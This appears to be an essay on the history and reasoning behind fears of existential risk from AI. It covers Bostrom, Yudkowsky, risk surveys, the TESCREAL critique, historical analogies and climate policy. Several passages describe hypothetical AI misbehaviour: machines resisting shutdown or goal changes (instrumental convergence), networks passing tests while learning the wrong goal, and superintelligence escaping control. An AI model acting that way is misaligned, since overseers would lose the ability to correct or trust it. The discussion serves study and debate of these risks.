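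Superintelligence comes up again later in the paper, among futures in which an advanced civilisation survives but realises only a small part of its potential. In one of these, the first superintelligence works perfectly, but a small group controls it, chooses its goals and uses it to impose their own values on everyone permanently. Solving the control problem would not prevent this outcome and might make it easier to bring about.

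Bostrom thought it misguided to put the total chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent. He still wanted superintelligence early, because he reasoned that people would have to face its dangers at some point, and once they had it, it could help them with the other dangers, above all nanotechnology.

That depends on numbers he did not give. If the dangers a superintelligence could remove add up to 0.1 per cent a year, for example, a ten-year delay would add about 1 percentage point of risk. The delay would be worth it only if researchers could use the decade to cut the risk from the machine itself by more than that, say from 10 per cent to 8.

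### Rees and Posner

The next two surveys came from outsiders. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Rees gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. His estimate concerned the collapse of civilisation, which the species could survive, so it differs from Leslie's and Bostrom's estimates of extinction, though people often compare them. Rees worried most about biotechnology in the hands of a few malicious or careless people, and was sceptical about superintelligence.

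Five years later, Rees was a little more receptive to the idea. In his foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a collection that Bostrom edited with the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, he repeated Good's line about the last invention that people need ever make, and advised readers to keep their minds "open, or at least ajar" to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. He discussed superintelligent robots, but analyzed costs and benefits in detail only for asteroids, accelerator accidents, global warming and bioterrorism. One of his methods uses a society's spending on prevention to calculate the implied probability of a disaster. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's example, a society that spends $1 million a year to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 billion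 is acting as if the annual chance were about 1 in 1,000. If the actual chance seems higher, the society is probably spending too little.

By this test, governments in 2004 were treating the chance of an AI catastrophe as practically zero, because they spent practically nothing to prevent one. Astronomers could check whether the probability implied by spending on asteroids was right, but nobody knew how to do the same for AI. It was also unclear what more spending would have achieved. As the editors point out, low spending proves nothing about a risk if a small sum already pays for every useful precaution.

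### Yudkowsky's chapter

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. According to Burden and colleagues, its original mission was to build safe advanced AI because such a system could do enormous good. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* set out a design for a mind that would be benevolent as well as intelligent. The institute later stopped trying to build or hasten advanced AI and turned to safety. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, describes the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute followed at Oxford in 2005. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page for its 2008 conference, lists global catastrophic risks as one of the institute's four research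 programmes.

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI in the book edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. The editors placed AI among the risks from unintended consequences, along with climate change and pandemics. They granted that the danger from AI was controversial and not imminent, but thought AI was arguably the main challenge to humanity's future. They also admitted that the evidence was stronger for some risks than for others. Astronomers can estimate the danger from asteroids by counting craters and tracking asteroids, but for many other risks the contributors had to rely on plausibility, analogy and personal judgement.

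Yudkowsky thought AI was the hardest of these dangers to discuss. It has no actuarial record, because nobody has ever built a superintelligence, and no settled physics to take the record's place. Physicists can say with great confidence that accelerators are safe, because cosmic rays with far more energy than any planned accelerator's beam have struck the Earth and Moon for billions of years without destroying either. No theory of intelligence sets a comparable limit on AI. Yudkowsky concluded that this uncertainty should make people more worried. I. J. Good's successors can fairly say that nobody has ruled out a high risk, though nobody has shown that the risk is high.

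A draft by Yudkowsky (2006) opens with the claim that by far the greatest danger of AI is that people decide too soon that they understand it. He thought they do this because they imagine the machine as a person. He cited a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil, whose subjects firmly believed that God could be in many places at once. But when they retold stories about God, they had him finish one task before starting the next. Another group read the stories with God replaced by a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. They made the same mistake, though less often.

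This habit misleads some people into expecting a machine to resent its makers, and others into expecting a very clever one to be wise and kind. Yudkowsky called the underlying error the fallacy of the giant cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of giant cheesecakes, because the machine would also have to want to bake them. Likewise, a machine's ability to kill everyone is no reason to think it would, so a pessimist has to explain where the harmful goal would come from.

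Yudkowsky described two ways the makers of a superintelligence could go wrong. They might choose a bad goal while thinking it a good one, as the early communists chose a system they sincerely believed would make people happy. Or they might choose a good goal but fail to put it into the machine. To illustrate the second, he told a story about American army researchers who trained a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed every test in the laboratory but failed at the Pentagon. All the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise cloudy weather. Yudkowsky admitted in a footnote that the story may be a legend, but said that failures of this kind are a real concern for anyone who builds neural networks. He worried that a superintelligence could pass its tests in the same way, and that its makers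 would no longer be able to correct it by the time anyone discovered the fault.

That last step depends on speed, which Yudkowsky explained with an analogy from nuclear physics. By December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had spent weeks stacking layers of uranium and graphite. At layer 57 the pile could sustain a chain reaction. Each splitting atom caused on average 1.0006 others to split, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. If the figure had been 0.9994, a single splitting atom would have led to about 1,700 splits in all, and the reaction would have died out. The physicists' steady work had suddenly taken them across a threshold. Yudkowsky thought steady work on AI could cross a similar one, with each improvement leading to slightly more than one further improvement.

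Fermi's nuclear pile is a good counterexample to the claim that slow progress so far guarantees slow progress later. It is much weaker evidence that AI has a similar threshold beyond which progress speeds up sharply. Fermi used theory to predict almost exactly which layer would make the pile critical. Nobody can make a comparable prediction for machines that improve themselves, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that his expectation of sharp jumps was an opinion and that he could not calculate them.

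If he is right about the jumps, the first machine to cross the threshold may determine everything that follows, so its makers have to succeed on the first attempt. He therefore had little hope for plans that need most governments or laboratories to behave well, and none for plans that need all of them to. He also thought neural networks were too opaque to be safe, and feared that researchers would perfect them anyway. He was right about this, as Burden and colleagues date the boom in neural networks to 2012, and today's leading systems are neural networks whose decisions their makers cannot fully explain.

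### From a chapter to a best-seller

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expanded his one paragraph of 2002 into a book. Burden and colleagues explain two of its central ideas. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine won't necessarily work out what is right and do it. Instrumental convergence is the idea that a machine with almost any goal, not just making paperclips, has reason to stay switched on, resist changes to that goal and acquire resources. Together, these ideas answer the objection that a machine would have to be malicious to be dangerous.

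The orthogonality thesis implies that an intelligent machine is not guaranteed to be good, but it doesn't establish how likely engineers are to build a bad one, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. A company that trains its system on human writing and human approval is not picking a goal at random. That training may shape the machine's real aims or only its behaviour, and the story of the tanks is a reason not to assume it shapes the aims.

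The book became a *New York Times* best-seller, and Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* summed up its argument as a warning that AI posed a greater danger than any previous technology, including nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, neural networks were learning to recognise images and play Atari games, and one soon beat a world champion at Go, so the subject no longer seemed remote.

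AI also began to appear on lists of threats commissioned by people outside the field. The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks with infinite impact* includes it, although the foundation's main concerns are climate change, other environmental damage and political violence. The report was not fully independent of the field, because one of its two lead authors worked at Bostrom's institute.

### What the numbers are worth

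The organisers of the Oxford conference in July 2008 informally surveyed participants, asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom reported the results in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008). The median answers for superintelligent AI were 10 per cent for at least a million deaths, 5 per cent for at least a billion and 5 per cent for human extinction. The corresponding figures for nanotechnology weapons were 25, 10 and 5 per cent. Medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly, but participants seem to have thought that an AI disaster that killed a billion people would kill everyone.

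The median estimate for extinction from all causes was 19 per cent. According to *Global catastrophic risk*, the conference report advised taking the results "with a grain of salt" because they probably reflected the participants' biases and left out some large risks, including climate change.

The other well-known set of figures comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at the same Oxford institute. In *The Precipice* (2020), he estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, with AI the largest source of risk at 1 in 10. He based these estimates on his own judgement after reading the research and talking to specialists, and he warned that any of the figures could easily be three times too high or too low. He started his AI estimate from roughly even odds that machines would surpass people at almost everything within the century. The 1 in 10 figure therefore implies a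 chance of about 1 in 5 that such machines, once built, would cause an existential catastrophe.

| Danger | Bostrom's order, 2002 | Extinction by 2100, Oxford survey, 2008 | Existential catastrophe within a century, Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 4th | 5% | 10% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 1st | 5% | no separate figure |
| Engineered pandemic | 5th | 2% | about 3% |
| Nuclear war | 2nd | 1% | 0.1% |
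| Natural pandemic | 9th | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Asteroid or comet | 10th | no figure | 0.0001% |
| Climate change | 11th (runaway warming only) | no figure | 0.1% |

These figures are judgements. The asteroid estimate rests on astronomical data, but no suitable data existed for the AI estimates of 5 and 10 per cent. The estimates also can't be tested against repeated outcomes. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 per cent chance of rain on a thousand days can check whether it rained on about a hundred of them, but Ord's estimate covers a single century and a single humanity. The columns also measure different things, since Ord counted permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Nanotechnology led the list in 2002 but had faded as a concern by 2020, which is a reason for caution about whatever leads the list now.

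Larger surveys have the same problem. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median respondent answered 5 per cent. The survey asked others about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. A narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it. The respondents probably had no settled estimate, and the change in wording doubled the median answer.

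The survey shows that the worry had spread beyond a few institutes. Many people who build these systems thought the chance of disaster was too high to ignore, whatever the exact figure.

### The 2023 statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists most responsible for modern neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

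The sentence doesn't mention climate change. This omission doesn't show that the signatories thought it less serious, because "such as" introduces examples, and Bill McKibben, among the best-known climate campaigners in the United States, signed it. But the examples chosen, pandemics and nuclear war, can kill enormous numbers of people within months, which makes them closer to the AI disaster that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described. The choice also matches the 2002 list, where nuclear war was near the top and global warming was at the bottom.

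The sentence contains no argument or probability, so somebody who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as readily as somebody who put it at 50. That is probably why so many people signed. The signatures are good evidence that leading researchers took the danger seriously, but they do not show how large it is.

Individual signatories have been more specific. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. He did not define the phrase, which could include many outcomes short of extinction. His motives are mixed, because his company sells AI and presents itself as more careful than its rivals. A frightening forecast may help to justify Anthropic's existence, but it is unlikely to attract customers.

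### Do the origins discredit the concern?

Some critics think the history is a reason to dismiss the worry. Rees's comparison of belief in the singularity with belief in the Rapture is the gentlest version of this argument. The singularity, as its keenest believers describe it, does resemble a religious end of the world, since it will come soon (in 2045, according to Kurzweil) and bring either paradise or destruction. In Bostrom and Cirkovic's own collection, James Hughes traces such expectations through Europe, India and China over several thousand years, and warns that few people who think about catastrophe are immune to them.

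People also described nuclear war as Armageddon, and the missiles were real, so the resemblance doesn't show that fears about AI are false. Rees was mocking confidence in a particular event, which is compatible with thinking that machines might become dangerous. A sceptic can still fairly use the comparison to discount anyone's feeling that the end is near, and to ask for the argument behind it. Bostrom gave sceptics a similar reason for doubt in 2002, when he wrote that he suspected people overrate disasters that make good stories, such as an invasion of robot warriors that human heroes beat back. His suspicion is a reason to discount the public's picture of an AI takeover, but it applies less to his own version, in which everybody dies, because that makes a worse story.

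Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who once co-led Google's AI ethics team, and Émile Torres make a more serious charge in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). They argue that seven overlapping movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL, inspired both the race to build AGI and the fear that AGI will kill everyone, and that talk of extinction diverts attention from harm AI companies already do, for instance to badly paid workers. The movements include transhumanism, which holds that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres trace the bundle back to twentieth-century eugenics.

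Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks appeared in a journal that began as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. There he counted it as an existential disaster if humanity survived but never became "posthuman", even if only because the technology proved too difficult. He also listed as a risk "dysgenic" pressure, the old eugenicist fear that less intelligent people have more children, though he thought evolution too slow for it to matter. In 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had sent to the extropian mailing list in the 1990s.

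Joy had faced an extreme case of the question of whether an argument's source discredits it. The passage that first alarmed him, about people drifting into dependence on machines, turned out to be by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but still saw some merit in his reasoning. He was right to separate the two. Critics can likewise examine the premises of Good, Bostrom or Yudkowsky, and identify any that are false, without sharing their hopes.

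The origin of a claim matters much more when the only evidence for it is somebody's judgement, because readers who cannot check a figure have to consider who produced it. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are likely to think such catastrophes unusually probable or important, and many of those at Oxford in 2008 had read the same few authors. The critique therefore seriously weakens the 2008 estimate of 5 per cent and Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, but it has little effect on the argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off.

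Some of the early circle's biases also favored superintelligence. Transhumanists wanted it. Yudkowsky founded an institute to build it, and Bostrom hoped to get it early. People are usually somewhat more credible when they report bad news about something they want. On the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Steve Fuller complained that Bostrom's idea of existential risk is "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because it dwells on the worst outcomes and neglects the opportunities. Gebru and Torres could reply that people find it flattering to believe their own field will decide the fate of the world, whether the ending is happy or not.

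People with quite different commitments reached similar worries about AI. Wiener published his warning three decades before the extropians started their mailing list. Joy wanted to stop research that transhumanists wanted to speed up, and McKibben had written a book against their programme before he signed the 2023 statement. They did not work in isolation, and Joy got much of his alarm from Kurzweil and Moravec. But a shared ideology cannot easily explain agreement among people who want opposite things. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field reported in 2025, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, so most had not got their concern from a close reading of Bostrom.

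Longtermism affects judgments of how bad extinction would be, but has almost no bearing on how likely it is. Extinction would be very bad even without counting future people, since a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. The critique has more force against the wider category of existential risk, because someone who does not want humanity to become posthuman has no reason to call a failure to do so a catastrophe.

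Gebru and Torres do not think AGI is safe, either. Engineers test a product against the job it has to do, and Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do every job. They want companies to build systems for defined tasks instead. Yudkowsky too now wants companies to stop trying to build superintelligence, and has called for an international ban, though Gebru and Torres would reject most of his reasons.

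## What a historical analogy can and cannot show

People on every side of the dispute about AI appeal to history. Optimists can point out that governments got rid of smallpox, and pessimists that nobody prevented the financial crash of 2008. Neither fact has any obvious bearing on AI, so each needs an argument to connect it, and these arguments vary widely in quality.

### From likeness to prediction

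The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the usual form of an argument from analogy. Applied to history, it goes like this:

1. The source case had features F.
2. The source case had outcome O.
3. The target case has features F.
4. So the target case will probably have outcome O.

An argument from analogy can have true premises and a false conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the Sun and get their light from it, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they are inhabited too. The similarities are real, but nobody has found any inhabitants.

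A similarity can even count against the conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they also live on Mars. Both places are freezing, but that similarity makes life on Mars less likely, because cold makes life harder. Mars was probably a better place for life 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer and so less like Antarctica. The things compared also need not look alike. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as the same system of relations among things that may have no surface likeness, so a computer program does not have to resemble a bomb for the history of the bomb to be relevant.

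In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes called the known similarities between two cases the positive analogy, and the known differences the negative analogy. The philosopher Mary Hesse built on his terms in 1966 by setting the two cases side by side in a table. The rows show how the cases resemble each other, and each column shows how the facts of one case are connected, especially what caused what. Hesse accepted an argument from analogy only if the shared features are causally connected to the outcome in the source case and the target has no essential difference from the source.

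The encyclopedia objects that which differences are essential depends on the conclusion being drawn, and it prefers the account of Paul Bartha, another philosopher. Bartha asks whoever draws the analogy to explain first how F led to O in the source case. A critic can then look for a critical disanalogy, a difference that stops F from leading to O in the same way in the target case.

This test exposes a gap in the reply to Butler that people will stay in charge of machines because they select them much as they breed dogs. People may remain in charge of dogs mainly because no dog can outthink its owner, rather than because dogs were bred to be useful. If so, the argument fails for a superintelligence, however closely engineers resemble breeders in other ways.

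Hesse's causal condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal, which attracts electricity, would also attract lightning. He was right, even though he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. But Franklin treated his analogy as a reason to do a test, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." Nobody can safely run the corresponding experiment with a superintelligence that might escape control, so an argument from historical analogy depends much more on understanding the causes in the earlier case. Historians often disagree about those causes, and they can't rerun the event with one thing changed.

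### Predicting, copying, warning and persuading

How closely a historical case must resemble the present depends on what the analogy is used for. Predicting how governments or companies will behave requires the closest resemblance, because the forces that produced the earlier behaviour must be present again at about the same strength, and nothing new can outweigh them.

Copying an institution requires less similarity between the two cases, because only the features that made it work have to carry over. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) looks for such features in five international security agreements to draw lessons for AI. One of them is the agreement behind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. A similar agency for AI would need something for its inspectors to find, but it wouldn't matter that software, unlike uranium, isn't a metal.

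Regulators can also copy an institution without quite noticing. Matthijs Maas of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, gives the example of officials who call AI systems "products", which implies that existing product-safety law is enough. According to The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, Maas warns that this could draw attention away from risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. Unlike a toaster, a machine that could resist its overseers might do its worst damage before it went on sale.

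A warning can rest on a single historical case, as Bostrom's warning about a nanotechnology arms race did, even if that case differs in other ways from the one it is applied to. The differences can also be informative. Hatz (2025) points out in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that it is useful to learn that a policy which once succeeded is unlikely to work for AI. But a warning is only a reason to check for a particular mistake. It doesn't show how likely the mistake is, and people who check may find that they aren't making it.

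An analogy can persuade even when the two cases are barely alike, provided the audience knows the earlier case and feels strongly about it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is unusually frank about putting clarity and usefulness ahead of precision, and it concedes that no historical analogy captures AI perfectly. It says it relies on nuclear arms control because the stakes are comparable, rival superpowers have a long record of building trust, and AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence. It sets aside chemical weapons treaties because more comparisons would "fragment our argument".

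That is a reasonable way to get a busy reader's attention. However, the shared intuitions would be just as strong if nuclear methods were useless for AI, so they are not evidence that those methods would work. The long record is better evidence, but the test for copying an institution still applies.

Many arguments from history are meant to show that an idea is worth investigating, rather than to predict what will happen. Darwin wrote in 1860 that the breeding of farm animals made natural selection probable only "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify investigating it. Most precedents for superintelligence can likewise justify looking into a danger. People go wrong when they accept a comparison for that purpose and later treat it as a measure of how large the danger is.

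### MIRI's six criteria

In 2013 Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tried to use history to predict how well policy-makers would handle the invention of AGI. It wanted to judge from this how much effort the problem deserved compared with other concerns. It asked Jonah Sinick to study how policy-makers had handled similar events. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* reports his first findings.

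MIRI and Sinick began with six features they expected the invention of AGI to have. They reasoned that a past event would be informative if it shared most of them. They compared AGI on all six with the eradication of smallpox, which was achieved by 1979 and is often cited as a triumph of global cooperation.

| Expected feature of AGI | Smallpox |
|---|---|
| It may become a major threat at a somewhat unpredictable time | No. The disease was thousands of years old when the campaign began |
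| The world may have very little experience of it | Partly. Nobody had eradicated a disease before, but several countries had eliminated smallpox at home |
| A good outcome may need difficult global coordination | Yes, though of a different kind |
| Adequate preparation may take a lot of careful work in advance | Partly. People had done most of that work before anyone announced the campaign |
| Policy-makers have strong personal incentives to solve it | Partly. Countries free of smallpox still paid for vaccination, which cost the United States about $100 million in 1968 |
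| Failure would be a global disaster, and success would benefit everyone | Yes. Smallpox was still killing about 2 million people a year in 1966 |

MIRI concluded that smallpox is only somewhat analogous to AGI and not especially relevant. That seems right, but the difference in difficulty is a better reason than the number of matches. Surprise, inexperience and a need for early preparation all make a problem harder, and smallpox mostly lacked them. Governments' success at this easier task is therefore weak evidence that they would succeed at a harder one. It would have been much more worrying if they had failed to eradicate smallpox despite these advantages.

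The campaign against smallpox succeeded because doctors had used a vaccine since the 1790s and health workers could learn from a failure in one district before they started on the next. A failure also left people with the disease they already had. None of this holds for a machine that its makers must control at the first attempt. Smallpox still supports the narrower conclusion that governments can keep up a worldwide programme for years when they have a method that works and can see the results.

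The fifth row also shows how loosely a case can fit a criterion. MIRI asked about policy-makers' personal incentives, but its evidence concerns national budgets, and policy-makers don't personally receive the money a country saves on vaccines. It is also doubtful that AGI meets the criterion. Policy-makers would die in an extinction like everyone else, but that gives them a strong incentive only if they believe extinction could happen.

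MIRI set geomagnetic storms aside because the danger was too small. These storms occur when eruptions on the Sun disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and one as large as the Carrington Event of 1859 could damage satellites and power grids. Sinick found estimates of the expected loss ranging from $30 million to $30 billion a year. Even the highest comes to $1.5 trillion over fifty years. MIRI treated the 2008 crash as roughly a once-in-fifty-years event and put its cost to Americans alone at about $13 trillion.

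The size of a risk matters because ignoring a small one may be sensible. If politicians ignore a danger that would do little harm, it doesn't follow that they would ignore one that could kill them. But average annual loss is a crude measure of a rare disaster, and ignoring a cheap precaution can be foolish even when the danger is modest. MIRI also had no clear threshold for how large a risk had to be to make a useful comparison. It thought the crash and smallpox were worth comparing, though both were far smaller than human extinction.

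MIRI published its work after only a few cases to get criticism, and said that it could not draw confident conclusions. Sinick based his view of the 2008 crash on one book, and for the ozone layer he summarised the first hundred pages of another. He tentatively concluded that climate change is too unlike AGI to teach much about it, and that the crash gives a small reason to doubt that policy-makers would cope with AGI.

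MIRI also had a stake in the answer, since evidence that policy-makers will cope suggests the world needs MIRI less. It tried to guard against bias by promising in advance to publish its whole email exchange with Sinick. Publishing the emails lets readers check his reasoning, but it can't correct for bias in which cases he and MIRI thought of.

### One likeness at a time

A historical case can be useful even if it resembles AI in only a few ways. *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* (Baum, de Neufville and colleagues, 2022), a peer-reviewed book chapter written mostly by people who worked at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, compares AI with four better-studied dangers, each chosen for a different similarity. Biotechnology is risky but has many good uses. Nuclear weapons matter enormously to military powers. Global warming comes partly from powerful companies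 pursuing profit. Asteroids could cause the most severe kind of damage, and people used to ridicule the idea of preparing for them.

Baum and colleagues drew four general lessons:

1. The extreme severity of a risk may not be enough to make people act on it.
2. People's incentives and their cultural and intellectual leanings affect how they see a risk, perhaps especially when its size is uncertain.
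3. Efforts to reduce a risk often succeed only with the support of people who stand to lose from them.
4. Wider social and political conditions do much to shape both the risks and the efforts to reduce them.

This approach fits Bartha's test better than MIRI's does because it ties each comparison to a particular mechanism. If companies play down a danger because admitting it would cost them money, the difference between selling coal and selling software matters less than whether AI companies face the same temptation and can act on it.

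The lessons are mostly warnings. One severe risk that people neglected is enough to prove that severity doesn't guarantee action. The point about incentives applies to everybody who estimates the danger from AI, including people whose careers depend on that danger being large. The point about potential losers is probably the most useful, because campaigners can act on it by finding out who would lose from a safety rule and winning some of them over or compensating them. The claim that social and political conditions have an influence is so general that it is hard to imagine a case that would contradict it.

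The lessons cannot be used to estimate how likely governments are to handle AI well, because the four cases were not chosen to be a representative sample.

### Fifty-five ways to describe AI

Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI), catalogued 55 analogies for AI used by experts, officials and the public. He sorted them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process, autocomplete), how people relate to it (a tool, a slave), what it is for (a weapon, the new electricity) or what side effects it has (a pollutant, an existential risk). *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors from Americans over a year and found 20 dominant ones.

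Most of these analogies aren't historical precedents, but some suggest one. Someone who calls AI the new electricity is likely to think about industry, jobs and inequality, while someone who compares it to nuclear weapons will think about rival states and proliferation. Because both may be right about something, Maas recommends asking which features a comparison highlights, which it hides, and what other comparisons were possible, rather than trying to find the correct analogy.

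He also argues that these choices affect policy. For more than a decade the US military described the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. Maas thinks this expanded the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. The word may well have helped, but foreign hackers would have given the Pentagon a reason to create something similar anyway, and nobody can say how much difference the word made.

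The effect is easier to see in court, because judges often decide new cases by comparing them to old ones. American law shields websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's maker may share some of that protection if a court likens the chatbot to a search engine, but could be liable for every false and damaging statement if the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content. The choice of analogy could therefore decide whether the product makes money.

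Experiments suggest that the effect on public opinion is real but limited. Maas cites a 2011 study in which some participants read about crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "beast" group leaned further towards policing and punishment, while the "virus" group gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Most of the "virus" group still preferred policing and punishment, but by a smaller majority.

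In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a different kind of framing on 815 people in the United States. Most of them read articles about chatbots or recommendation systems, in two versions that differed only in whether the wording made the systems sound human. The wording had little or no immediate effect on their opinions, including on whether people might lose control of AI. Another 97 participants read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, and their views changed substantially.

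One passage in those articles warned that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The experiment can't show whether that comparison changed anyone's mind, because the articles contained many other claims. It does suggest that what people read about AI matters more than small choices of vocabulary. Hou and colleagues measured only the effect of a single sitting, and a comparison that people hear for years might do more. An analogy written into law can keep shaping decisions even if it no longer persuades anybody.

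### Which cases get counted

Using several precedents avoids dependence on one, but someone has to choose them. A rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace illustrates the effect of that choice. If something has succeeded s times in n cases, the rule puts the chance of success next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Suppose a writer lists five dangerous technologies and judges that governments handled two of them well. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 3/7 chance, or about 43 per cent, that they will handle the next one well. If a critic adds two cases the writer forgot, both failures, the chance falls to 3/9, or about 33 per cent. If both had been successes, it would have risen to 5/9, or about 56 per cent. Either change moves the forecast by about 10 points or more without any new information about AI.

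Disagreement about what counts as success has the same effect. The Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war, but Sinick tentatively counted it against policy-makers because of the risks they had taken. If the critic persuades the writer that one of the two original successes was luck, the score becomes one success in five and the chance falls to 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

Laplace's rule also assumes that every case has the same unknown chance of success and that the cases are independent of one another. Real problems differ in difficulty, and governments sometimes learn from the previous one. The rule gives a 50 per cent chance of success before any cases are counted, and one success raises it to 67 per cent, so with so few cases, much of the estimate comes from the formula.

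Survivorship bias is worse for extinction, and more research can't remove it. Suppose a historian finds eight past threats to human survival and no extinctions. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1 in 10 chance that the next such threat will kill everyone. But any living historian will find no extinctions, whether those threats were trivial or humanity was extremely lucky.

Some collections of cases are unsuited to this kind of counting. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gathers historical parallels for thirteen risks from superintelligence. This illustrates the risks well, but anyone who looks for disasters of a certain kind will find them. The paper claims that a much smarter and better-organised newcomer "typically rebuilds the environment to suit its own ends". Supporting "typically" would also require counting the newcomers that did not. An optimist who collects only false alarms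 has the same problem.

The best protection against picking cases to suit a conclusion is to decide which cases to include before looking at how they turned out. A researcher might include every technology that a national academy of science warned about before it came into wide use, and then accept whatever the list contains. The researcher still has to decide how broad the rule should be. A rule that admits all new technologies would produce a long list, mostly of things like bicycles and refrigerators, but a rule that admits only inventions that could outthink their inventors would exclude every past case.

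## Climate change as a precedent

Scientists have been warning governments about global warming for almost half a century, and a long public record shows how governments responded. People who expect a slow response to AI often cite that record. It is detailed enough to show a good deal about why governments responded late to climate change, although one case can't show how often they respond late to dangers in general.

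### From Arrhenius to Paris

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6°C. He expected this to take many centuries and looked forward to a milder climate. Continuous measurements of the gas began in 1958 on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and soon showed it rising every year. In 1979 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, put the warming from a doubling at about 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C. The foreword to the Charney report warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

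In 1988 two UN agencies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research for governments. Its first report, in 1990, stated with certainty that human emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but said scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the result unequivocally in the temperature record. MIRI dates the finding of substantial human-caused warming to that report, which is a few years too early, but correctly says there was a strong consensus by 2001.

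Governments signed three main agreements on climate change. The 1992 climate convention committed nearly all of them to preventing dangerous interference with the climate, but set no binding limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding limits for rich countries only, and the United States never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, nearly every country has a target, but each country chooses its own and faces no penalty for missing it.

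The length of the delay between expert agreement and government action depends on how each is defined. The convention came two years after the first IPCC report. Paris came 25 years after that report and 36 years after Charney's. If action means cutting global emissions below their 1990 level, it still hasn't happened. Fossil fuels and cement released roughly 23 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 and about 38 billion in 2025. Governments promised action fairly quickly but have been very slow to follow through, so an early declaration about AI would be weak evidence that they are handling it well.

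### Why the response was late

The argument from this history to AI goes as follows:

1. Governments responded late to climate change because the harm was delayed and spread across the world, while the costs of acting would have fallen at once on powerful industries.
2. The risk from AI has the same features.
3. So governments will probably respond late to AI.

The first premise is largely right. A government that taxes petrol loses votes immediately, while most of the benefit goes to people in other countries or people not yet born. But the premise leaves out that ordinary people also bear the costs. Drivers, not oil companies, forced the French government to abandon a fuel tax rise in 2018. The premise also leaves out the lack of a cheap substitute for fossil fuels. According to the 2023 essay *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, solar panels cost about 400 times as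 much in 1975 as in 2023, and honesty from the oil industry could not have made them affordable in the 1970s.

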